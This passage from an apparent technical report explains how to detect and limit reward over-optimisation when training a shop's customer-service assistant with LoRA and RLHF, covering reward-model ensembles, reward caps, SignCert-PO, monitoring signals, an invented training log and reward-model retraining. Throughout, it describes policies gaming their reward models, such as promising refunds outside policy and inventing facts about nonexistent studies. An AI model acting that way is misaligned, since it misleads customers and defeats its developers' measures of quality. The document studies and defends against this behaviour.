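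This looks like unstable training rather than over-optimisation. In the runs with a batch size of 256, accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero throughout at ranks 64, 128 and 256. These adapters never learned the task, so there was no early improvement for further training to spoil. Stopping earlier, which gives a better policy when a run is over-optimised, would not help here because the shop's assistant would still have learned nothing.

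It is unclear why the adapters failed. Kazakov and Javat kept $\alpha$ at 32 and divided it by the rank, so larger first updates don't explain the failure. The failed adapters also didn't change the model in unusually few directions. By a measure that weights stronger directions more heavily, the failed rank-256 adapter used about 18 of a possible 256 directions, and the successful rank-64 adapter used about 14 of a possible 64.

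A rank of 128 doesn't always cause this collapse. Thinking Machines didn't see it with the same base model, although they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for all ranks, and they note that tuning it for each rank could move the point of failure. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) varied the rank from 8 to 128 on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a method that combines rewards and distillation. Average reward after 100 steps ranged only from 0.824 to 0.844, and rank 128 was among the best.

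They recommend other kinds of adapter, including DoRA, which splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies the low-rank update only to the direction. DoRA reached 75.0% at rank 64 with the smallest batch size, but they didn't test it at rank 128, where LoRA failed. These results aren't yet a strong reason for the shop to switch.

### Choosing the settings

A rank of 16 is a reasonable start for the shop. It came close to or beat full fine-tuning on all four of Sidahmed and colleagues' tasks in the table, and it is well below the ranks that failed for Kazakov and Javat. A rank of 32, which *LoRA Primer* gives as the default for Thinking Machines Lab's training service, would also be fine. Lowering the rank is not a good way to try to prevent over-optimisation, because the film-review results show that an adapter can over-optimise badly and no experiment has found a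 safe rank.

The shop can keep $\alpha$ fixed at 32. With the Adam optimiser, the size of the early updates depends on $\alpha$ multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling either has much the same effect at the start. Sun and colleagues lost about six points of win rate when they used $\alpha = 1$ instead of 64, probably because the adapter learned too slowly. The shop should also check whether its program raises $\alpha$ automatically with the rank, because changing the rank would then change the step size too.

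The adapter should cover the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers. Thinking Machines found that a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers alone did better than a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers alone, though the two had about the same number of weights. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning. Leaving out the feed-forward layers might slow the drift, but that makes the run safer only if it produces better replies at the same KL, and no experiment here shows that it does. A rank-16 adapter on both kinds of layer in an 8-billion-parameter model has about 44 million weights, which take up 87 megabytes at two bytes each.

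The learning rate needs the most care. A good first guess is ten times the rate that works for full fine-tuning, so if that is $10^{-6}$, the shop would start at $10^{-5}$. Thinking Machines suggest about fifteen times for runs of under a hundred steps, because $B$ starts at zero and the adapter learns more slowly at first. Rates three times lower and three times higher are also worth trying. Staff should compare the resulting assistants at the same KL, because after the same number of steps, the one trained at the highest rate will usually have moved furthest.

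The shop should keep the KL penalty, which adds little time or memory. Removing it shortened Rottman and colleagues' runs by only about 5 to 11% on average, and with LoRA the reference policy needs no second copy of the model. Sun and colleagues suggest dropping the reference policy to save memory, but the shop could not then measure the KL or enforce its budget. If the shop does train without a penalty, it should still measure the KL on a sample of replies every few steps and stop when the KL reaches the budget. It should also repeat the pilot whenever it changes the rank, $\alpha$, the adapted layers or the learning rate, since any of these can change how fast the KL grows and where the replies start to get worse.

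## Limiting and detecting over-optimisation during the run

A KL budget gives the shop a rough stopping point, but the replies can get worse well before the run reaches it. The shop can lower this risk by changing how it uses the reward scores, without changing the reward model's weights. It also needs to detect when the replies start to get worse and keep an earlier adapter to restore.

### Combining several reward models

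Suppose the shop trains five reward models on the same staff comparisons, each with a different random seed, and freezes them. If one has learned by chance to give extra points for mentioning the warehouse, the others may not have. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ that the models give a reply: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, $\bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$.

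Here are some invented scores for the customer whose headphones died after six weeks, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promise | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Repair instructions | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Vague reply mentioning the warehouse | 2.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.6 | 0.76 |

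A single inflated score is enough to make the mean rank the vague reply above the repair instructions. The other two rules correct this, but none of the three demotes the refund promise, because all five reward models were trained on the same comparisons and so all overrate it.

In the experiments behind these rules, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy was trained with PPO against five small reward models, and a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gold reward. With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of gold reward. Without any KL penalty, the two rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Ensembles of four and five reward models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did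 noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining seed. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the average win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the pretraining ensemble. The shop's cheap option, five adapters on one base model, would be the weaker kind of ensemble because its members would share a pretraining seed.

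Even in the pretraining ensembles, the members shared errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy was producing outputs on which all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

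Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so scores from different reward models may not be comparable. If one of the five models scored every reply to this customer three points lower than the others did, it would always supply the lowest score, and the shop would in effect be using only that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. If the reward models are already frozen, the shop can instead subtract each model's average over the group of replies from its scores before combining the scores.

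The reward models can take up little memory if they are adapters on one shared base, but the program has to score every reply five times. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that use fewer resources, including several score heads on one shared network, and cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than the multi-head design. Reward models from different model families would probably make more varied errors, but they would require holding several base models in memory.

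### Capping a reward where it stops being informative

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the term "proxy point" for the reward at which true quality peaks. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards, one for how closely the wording matched a human reply and one for whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they used an average of other text-quality metrics, which rose and then fell as either reward increased.

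Their method makes each proxy point a target. Let $\theta_i$ be the target for reward $i$ and $v_i$ its current average. The program keeps a number $\xi_i$ for each reward, updates it by

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i),$$

and uses $\tanh(\xi_i)$ as that reward's weight. The rest of the objective keeps the KL low. Suppose the shop had a separate reward model for politeness, with a target of 1.5 and $\eta = 0.5$. At an average of 1.1, $\xi$ rises by 0.2 and politeness counts for more. At 1.9 it falls by 0.2, and if the average stays too high the weight becomes negative, so training makes the replies less effusive.

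This method scored best at the end of training, slightly ahead of a variant that stops weighting a reward once it has passed its target. It also held up better than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding the targets took ten initial runs, though Moskovitz and colleagues also used ten runs to choose the fixed weights for ordinary PPO. The best pair of targets also differed from the pair found by optimising each reward alone. A later version searches for the targets within a single run of twice the length, but it has to keep querying the true measure.

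*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and takes the proxy point from a gold model. For the shop, this would be like stopping at a certain reward, except that training would continue to remove policy drift that isn't needed for that reward. The cap applies to an average, which is a weakness because an average of 1.5 could come from uniformly decent replies or from a mixture of repair instructions and refund promises.

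### Distrusting fragile advantages

SignCert-PO, a method that Ono and colleagues proposed in April 2026, uses the frozen reward model's last layer to estimate which replies have an unreliable advantage. It does not need the extra reward models that ensembles require or the pilot runs that caps require.

A typical reward model computes its score as $w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a vector of features from the network's last layer and $w$ is a vector of weights. If the advantage is the score minus the group's average, then reply $j$ has

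$$A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w+\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. For a $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$, that change is at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The shortest $\delta$ that can bring the advantage to zero, where its sign flips, therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

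SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the advantage's worst-case value within that range of weights. For each batch, the program picks $\epsilon$ so that a chosen fraction of replies has $\Delta_j < \epsilon$. The multiplier is negative for those replies, which reverses the direction of their update.

In the earlier group of four replies, the scores average 0.5. With invented feature distances and $\epsilon = 0.4$, three of the replies come out as follows (the fourth has an advantage of zero):

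| Reply | Advantage | Distance from average features | $\Delta_j$ | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promise | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Repair instructions | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Blunt refusal | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | −1.2 |

The refund promise has the highest score, but training now makes it less likely because its features are so unusual that a small change in the weights could reverse its advantage. If its distance were 1.5 instead of 5.0, the adjusted advantage would be 0.9 and training would still favour it. A large $\Delta_j$ means only that the sign is stable. If the reward model has learned a clear preference for refund promises, the sign could be stable and still be wrong.

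Ono and colleagues compared the method with several others, using a gold model to judge replies against reference responses. Besides a three-member ensemble with a disagreement penalty, they tested BSPO, the behaviour-supported method from the 2025 paper above, which discourages replies outside the range of the original data. They also tested AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which estimates a single reward model's uncertainty to avoid the cost of an ensemble. The win rates after training were:

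| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Seconds per step, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Dr. GRPO, no extra defence | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 10.67 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 10.76 |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 13.37 |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 16.32 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 10.78 |

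These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of the 2023 experiments. The ensemble improved results on instructions but worsened them on summaries. Its members were smaller than the single reward model in the other runs, but three full-sized members did no better on the Pythia summaries, at 5.9%. An ensemble of five might have done better. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code.

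SignCert-PO adds almost no computation, and it did much better than the alternatives on two of the three tasks. But most of its lead over plain Dr. GRPO on the Pythia summaries comes from comparing the policies at the end of training. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. A team using plain Dr. GRPO could have recovered about 35 of the 39 points between the final policies by saving checkpoints and picking the best one. SignCert-PO also failed to prevent collapse when the KL coefficient was as low as 0.001, so it doesn't replace the KL penalty.

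In a related approach, Ackermann and colleagues penalise the size of the policy gradient. They argue that true quality should change little between similar replies, so a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error, and keeping the gradient small steers training away from such peaks. The method needs a second gradient calculation at each update, but it outperformed a KL penalty in their experiments. They note that the theory does not cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong. The refund promise may well be in such a region, if every polite wording of it scores about 2.0.

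I would try SignCert-PO before an ensemble, because it takes less compute and the shop can add it without training anything new. None of these defences is likely to remove an error that came from the staff's comparisons.

### Does a cautious starting policy make things worse?

Sahoo and colleagues report a result that would matter to the shop, because their set-up is close to the one described here. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B against the average score of three frozen 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K. Before the online training, they prepared three starting policies with DPO, using $\beta$ values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. The reported damage from reward hacking rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, even though a higher $\beta$ should keep a policy closer to its reference, which many teams would consider safer.

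The damage measure starts from a gap between the two rewards, each divided by its own starting size:

$$G(t) = \frac{\bar r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(0)|+\varepsilon} - \frac{\bar r_{\mathrm{true}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\mathrm{true}}(0)|+\varepsilon}.$$

The damage is the area under the positive parts of this curve. The constant $\varepsilon$, about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, prevents division by zero.

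Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage, with $p < 0.05$, but no ranking of three results can reach that threshold. Three results can fall in six orders, so even if $\beta$ has no effect, the chance of a perfectly rising order is one in six, and the chance of a perfectly rising or falling order is one in three. The claim may come from the usual approximate formula, which gives a $p$-value of zero for any perfect ranking, however few the points. Sahoo and colleagues also advise others to run at least three seeds per condition, but they report no variation between seeds for their own runs.

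The gap is hard to interpret. It was mostly negative, which by Sahoo and colleagues' own formula means that the true reward had grown more than the proxy, relative to where each began. They instead read it as the proxy overestimating true performance. The damage figures therefore come from the brief periods when the gap was positive.

In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to about minus three million, most likely because the policy got every answer wrong at the first evaluation. Its starting accuracy would then be zero, and dividing a later accuracy of 36% by $\varepsilon$ would give three million. If so, almost any correct answer after that would have made the gap hugely negative, and the formula would have recorded no damage at that point. The least cautious policy could therefore have a low damage score only because its accuracy started at zero.

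The proxy half of the formula has a similar flaw, since it depends on the scores' arbitrary zero point. If the proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 1.5, it triples. Adding 9.5 to every score doesn't change the training signal, but it turns the same rise into one from 10 to 11, which is 10%.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are. They argue that a high $\beta$ narrows the starting policy, which then finds the reward models' blind spots faster. However, the three starting policies had almost equal entropy, at 0.81 to 0.82. During online training, entropy rose slightly for the high-$\beta$ policy and fell slightly for the low-$\beta$ policy. The high-$\beta$ policy's replies were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although Sahoo and colleagues conclude that these replies move outside it.

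The paper also states that entropy cannot rise with $\beta$, but the derivative in its appendix is positive or zero, which would mean that entropy cannot fall. That result holds only if the reference policy is uniform, because the calculation omits the reference policy's term. In the shop's case with two possible replies, the entropy of the KL-penalised optimum is about 0.004 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.54 at $\beta=1$, then falls towards the reference policy's 0.33 as $\beta$ grows further.

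The strength of the online KL penalty also scales with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies, and even a real difference in damage couldn't be attributed to the cautious start alone. A cautious start could still contribute to damage, since a policy with little variety gives online training less to choose from. A fair test would use the same online penalty throughout, several seeds per condition, and plain curves of accuracy and raw reward. Until someone runs such a test, the shop has no good reason to choose a less cautious starting policy or to adopt the paper's recommended limit of $\beta = 1.082$.

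### What to watch

The most important signal is a held-out measure that is never used as a reward or for routine tuning. For this, the shop could at each saved checkpoint repeat the pilot run's blind comparison with the starting assistant, using 300 fresh messages.

An automatic judge is cheaper but can share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a general language model that had not seen that data. Win rates also depend on the judge. When Ono and colleagues replaced their gold model with a judge from an unrelated family, SignCert-PO's win rate on the Pythia summaries fell from 60.0% to 43.7%, although the methods ranked in the same order.

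Staff can't judge hundreds of replies every few minutes, so the program also needs cheaper signals:

| Signal | How to measure it | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Log-ratios on fresh replies, every few steps | A sudden acceleration |
| Reply length | Average and longest tenth | Growth that customers' questions don't explain |
| Entropy | Average over tokens | A steep fall, or many replies with the same opening |
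| Agreement between reward models | Rank correlation with a spare frozen model | A steady decline |
| Surface features | Share of replies with lists, apologies or refund promises | A large departure from the staff's replies |

None of these signals alone shows that the replies are getting worse. Replies may get longer, for instance, because the assistant now explains the repair properly. The shop can use its pilot run to see how each signal behaves before and after the held-out measure peaks.

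The spare reward model should not influence training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' scores for the policy's replies agreed less and less as training went on, so falling agreement is a useful warning. It is less useful once training penalises disagreement. In the noisy-label experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the variance between reward models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a penalty on disagreement. Part of that difference reflects less over-optimisation, but part may be that the policy learned to avoid replies that the models score differently.

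Researchers have also found possible warning signs inside the policy. In one run that Ackermann and colleagues describe, the size of the gradient rose as the true reward collapsed. Logging gradient size adds almost no computation. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80. The similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run where the policy exploited a loophole they had planted. *InfoRM* (2024) derives an indicator from the reward model's internal features, but the shop would have to train that kind of reward model from the start. I would treat all three as reasons to read more replies, since the evidence for them comes from few settings.

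Reading replies is still the best way to find an exploit that no metric tracks. At each checkpoint, the program can pick the 50 highest-scoring replies and 50 random ones, shuffle them, and hide the scores. Staff then mark each reply as acceptable or not. If they accept fewer of the top-scored replies than of the random ones, the reward model is rewarding something the shop doesn't want.

Before the real run, the shop can do a short trial run with a secret bonus for some harmless phrase, to check whether staff notice the exploit and the alarms go off. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) similarly trained models on a fake reward and tracked how often they used the word "absolutely". Within 100 steps, nearly all responses contained it, and models that reason before answering reached that point sooner.

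### A worked log

The following log is invented. The run has a KL budget of 10 nats, and the program saves the adapter every 100 steps. "Agreement" is the rank correlation between the training reward model's scores and the spare reward model's scores.

| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | Words per reply | Entropy (nats per token) | Agreement | Unacceptable in top 50 | Held-out win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
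| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 3 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 3 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 96 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 4 | 69% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 124 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 15 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 158 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 27 | 61% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 187 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 32 | 55% |

Someone monitoring only the reward and the KL would see no reason to stop this run. The proxy reward rises at every checkpoint and the KL stays below its budget, but by the sixth checkpoint the assistant has lost nearly all its advantage over the starting assistant.

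At checkpoint 4, the held-out win rate has fallen by two points. With 300 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so this could easily be chance. The rise from 4 to 15 unacceptable replies among the top 50 is much harder to attribute to chance, and length, entropy and agreement have all changed faster than before. When staff read the unacceptable replies, they find long, warm messages that promise refunds to customers outside the thirty-day limit.

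The shop should write its stopping rule before the run, so that nobody is tempted to continue just because the reward is still rising. A simple rule is to stop if more than 10 of the top 50 replies are unacceptable, or if the held-out win rate stays below its best value for two checkpoints in a row. Here the rule stops the run at checkpoint 4, one checkpoint earlier than the win rate alone would have. If the staff's verdicts arrive late, the shop loses only some computing time, because every adapter is saved on disk.

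The shop then restores checkpoint 3, which has about the same win rate as checkpoint 4 but a lower KL and far fewer bad replies among its top-scoring ones. To restore it, the shop loads both adapter matrices and confirms that the assistant gives the same token probabilities on a few stored replies as it did at step 300. To resume training, the shop would also need the optimiser's state and any running reward statistics from that step. It should change the reward model or the settings first, because otherwise the assistant would probably learn to make the same promises again.

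### How repeated choices wear out the held-out measure

Checkpoint 3's 69% win rate is probably a little too high. The shop chose that checkpoint partly because of its win rate, so it selected for luck as well as quality, just as best-of-n sampling selects for errors in the reward model.

Suppose all six checkpoints had a true win rate of 65% and independent errors. The best of the six would still score about 68.5% on average. If the shop repeated the run ten times with different settings and picked the best of the 60 checkpoints, the winner would average about 71.4%, with no real improvement. The inflation is smaller when every checkpoint answers the same messages, because the errors are then partly shared. But if the shop reuses the messages over many rounds, it will settle on settings that suit those 300 messages and the tastes of the people judging them.

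The research has this problem too. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the win rates in the table above are probably somewhat too high.

To limit the damage, the shop can use three separate sets of messages. It compares learning rates, KL coefficients and other settings on a tuning set, and uses the held-out set only to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to restore. Staff then judge the chosen checkpoint on an unused final set, and the shop reports that win rate, whatever it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding adversarial prompts and safety tests at this stage. If the shop makes changes because the result is disappointing, the final set becomes another tuning set and the shop needs a new final set. A shop that receives messages every day can replace all three sets at little cost beyond paying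 for the judging.

### Resetting instead of stopping

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) offers an alternative to ending the run. The program keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, then resets the average to the starting model. Because the average lags behind the policy, each reset undoes part of the recent drift while keeping some of what the policy has learned.

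Suppose one weight moves steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, and the average keeps 98% of its old value at each step. By step 100 the average has reached 0.57, so resetting the weight to the average keeps a little over half the movement. A slower average would pull the policy back further.

Unlike the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested, Elastic Reset pulls the policy itself back, and it leaves the training objective unchanged.

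With a LoRA adapter, the method adds little overhead because the average covers only the adapter. However, averaging $A$ and $B$ separately is not the same as averaging their product. If a one-entry adapter goes from $B=0$, $A=1$ to $B=2$, $A=3$, the average of the two products is 3, but the product of the averages is 2. Separate averages are still a reasonable choice because they keep the rank fixed. The shop should measure the KL after each reset, though, instead of assuming how far back the policy has gone. Resetting the average to its starting point means restoring $A$'s original random values as well as zeroing $B$. I would also clear the optimiser's running averages, since they describe gradients at the old weights.

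The paper reports higher reward with less drift on a small translation benchmark and a film-review sentiment task, and a better technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. These results are encouraging for drift that isn't needed to earn a high reward, such as the loss of fluency when a policy trains for a narrow goal. It is less clear that resets help when the bad behaviour earns a high reward. After each reset, the frozen reward model would still give the refund promise a higher score, and the assistant would start learning to make it again.

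## When to keep, correct or replace the reward model

Resetting an adapter or restoring an earlier one does not correct the reward model's errors. Large developers dealt with these errors early on by collecting new preferences as their models changed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace this practice to work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. Bai and colleagues' reward models were unreliable on high-scoring replies because the preference data contained too few of them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, count Meta's Llama 2 (2023) among the later systems that periodically retrained the reward model on the current policy's outputs.

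New labels are expensive, and the shop has other options:

| Choice | What changes | New labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it frozen | Only the policy | None | Errors grow as replies and messages change |
| Correct it | The weight of each old comparison | None | The old comparisons may not cover the problem |
| Retrain it between rounds | The reward model, then the policy | Some each round | Cost, and bad habits that the policy carries over |
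| Update it with the policy | Both, throughout the run | Depends on the method | The reward model may reinforce its own errors |

### When a frozen reward model is still good enough

A held-out win rate can fall because of the reward model or for other reasons, such as a learning rate that is too high. To check the reward model, the shop can repeat the pre-run staff test with 300 pairs of replies from the current assistant. Suppose the reward model agreed with staff on 75% of the starting assistant's pairs and now agrees on 60%. Chance would rarely produce so large a drop, but the new pairs may be harder to judge, because training often makes replies more alike. If two members of staff used to agree with each other on 80% of pairs and now agree on 64%, the reward model's agreement with staff has fallen about as much as their agreement with each other, so harder pairs could explain the drop.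 If they still agree on 80%, the reward model is less reliable on the new replies.

Even then, training may have stopped helping without doing much harm. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies against frozen reward models for 600 steps with a KL penalty. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. But gold reward levelled off and finished at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. A shop that sees such a plateau can stop the run and keep the assistant it has.

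An evaluation of the reward model should check specific behaviours first, because the average concealed a serious fault in one of the reward models, which scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty. Policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in their answers to 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training.

The same experiments also tested keeping the reward model frozen while a better judge checked some replies during training. The judge's gold score replaced the reward model's proxy score for each checked reply, and the program subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the reply by more than a set tolerance. Checking 20% of replies with mild penalties produced a win rate of 71.4% over the starting policy. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large produced 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without checks.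 The expected penalty was the same in both cases, but the larger penalties let a few samples dominate each update.

A run with 10,000 messages and eight replies to each would give the shop 80,000 replies. Checking 20% of them would mean 16,000 checks, far too many for its staff. A stronger language model with access to the purchase date and the refund policy could check them instead, but its mistakes would then affect the reward.

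### Retraining between rounds

Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million (160 million in some runs), and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. In each round, they sampled two replies from the latest policy for each of 1,000 instructions, used the gold model to pick the better reply in each pair, and trained a new proxy on these choices. They then froze the proxy and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

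Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of about that size from all the rounds, takes less compute. Both approaches did less well than pooling but much better than a single round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth with all three approaches.

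In the runs that used only the latest comparisons, the reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons in both the first and fourth rounds, so fresher data helped even without more of it. Pooling also increases the amount of data, to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. The first reward model may have been unusually weak, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance. A team that already has 10,000 comparisons would probably gain less from each extra round.

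Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. At the smaller size, averaging the scores or weights of old reward models did about as well as using the newest one alone, and worse than pooling data. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point also made a large difference. Restarting from the original supervised model in every round, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's final weights over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the outputs losing variety after so much training. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and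 final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had over-optimised most did not recover.

#### Starting a fresh adapter

None of these policies used LoRA, but the results suggest that the shop should start a fresh adapter when it changes the reward model. This restores the starting assistant exactly, because a new adapter has no effect until its first update. As with Elastic Reset, the program should also clear the optimiser's running averages. Baseten's *Write small, learn forever* (2025), a design sketch for adapters that learn continually, explains that the old averages would push a new adapter in the same direction as the last one.

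The compromise start is simple too, at least after the first round. Multiplying the old $B$ by 0.5 halves the adapter's change to every weight matrix, which moves the policy's weights halfway back to where they started. Staff would still have to check the result, since halving the weight change may not halve the bad behaviour.

A fresh adapter has to relearn everything useful that the old one had learned, so restarting wastes some training. Restarting may be unnecessary if the assistant still performs well.

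### Forecasting what a replacement will do

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward model partway through training. Three policies first trained for at least 600 steps against a reward model built from 3,000 comparisons. They then either kept that reward model or switched to one of three better ones, built from 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. Within 30 steps of every switch, the gold reward was higher and the gap between proxy and gold reward was narrower than without a switch.

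This seems to conflict with the failed recoveries in the four-round experiment. However, the policies that failed to recover had over-optimised badly under a very weak KL penalty, while gold reward had only levelled off for those that responded well to a switch. It may therefore be reasonable to continue from a checkpoint that staff still like, but a fresh adapter is safer after a collapse.

The shop can estimate the effect of a new reward model before training against it. It samples about 16 replies to each message from the current assistant and scores them with both reward models. For any feature $f$ of a reply, such as its length or whether it promises a refund, the expected early change is proportional to

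$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\mathrm{new}} - r_{\mathrm{old}})\big],$$

where the covariance is taken among replies to the same message. If replies with the feature gain more from the change of reward model than other replies do, the feature should become more common. With GRPO, the program should first divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation for that message.

Suppose the assistant promises the six-week customer a refund half of the time and otherwise sends repair instructions. The old reward model gives the promise 2.0 and the instructions 1.0, and the new one gives them 0.5 and 1.5. The scores change by −1.5 and +0.5, so the covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-1.5 - 0.5) = -0.5$, and promises should become rarer. If the assistant already promises a refund 99.9% of the time, the covariance is only −0.002. The new reward model would at first push the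 policy away from promises 250 times less strongly, because the assistant hardly ever produces the better reply. This may be part of why over-optimised policies are hard to recover.

For the real replacements, the forecast got the direction right in all seven cases where it was the same for every policy, and it explained 66% of the change after 200 steps. It also correctly predicted that formatting and length would increase under all three better reward models. A replacement can improve the replies overall and still reward something the shop doesn't want.

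Forecasts of the gap between proxy and gold reward did not stay accurate for as long. In separate runs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered how much the reward model valued headings, lists and summaries. The forecast ranked these alterations almost perfectly after 30 steps, but the order had reversed by step 200. Policies moved furthest after an alteration that lowered the reward for something they did often. The shop's repair would be this kind of change, since it lowers the reward for a very common promise. A short trial with the new reward model is therefore not enough, and the shop should repeat the forecast at a later checkpoint.

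### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues call their method of reweighting old comparisons off-policy corrected reward modelling. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that wrote the replies. Suppose training has made refund promises five times as likely, and repair instructions and requests for the order number half as likely. A comparison between a promise and repair instructions then gets a weight of 2.5, and one between repair instructions and a request for the order number gets 0.25.

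The program trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with these weights, and continues training the policy. Each time it switches to a retrained reward model, it also resets the critic and the optimiser. It then measures the KL penalty from the current policy, because the corrected reward model should be most accurate on that policy's replies. The method needs no new replies or labels, but it works only if the shop knows which policy wrote the old replies, so the shop couldn't apply it to drafts that its staff wrote themselves.

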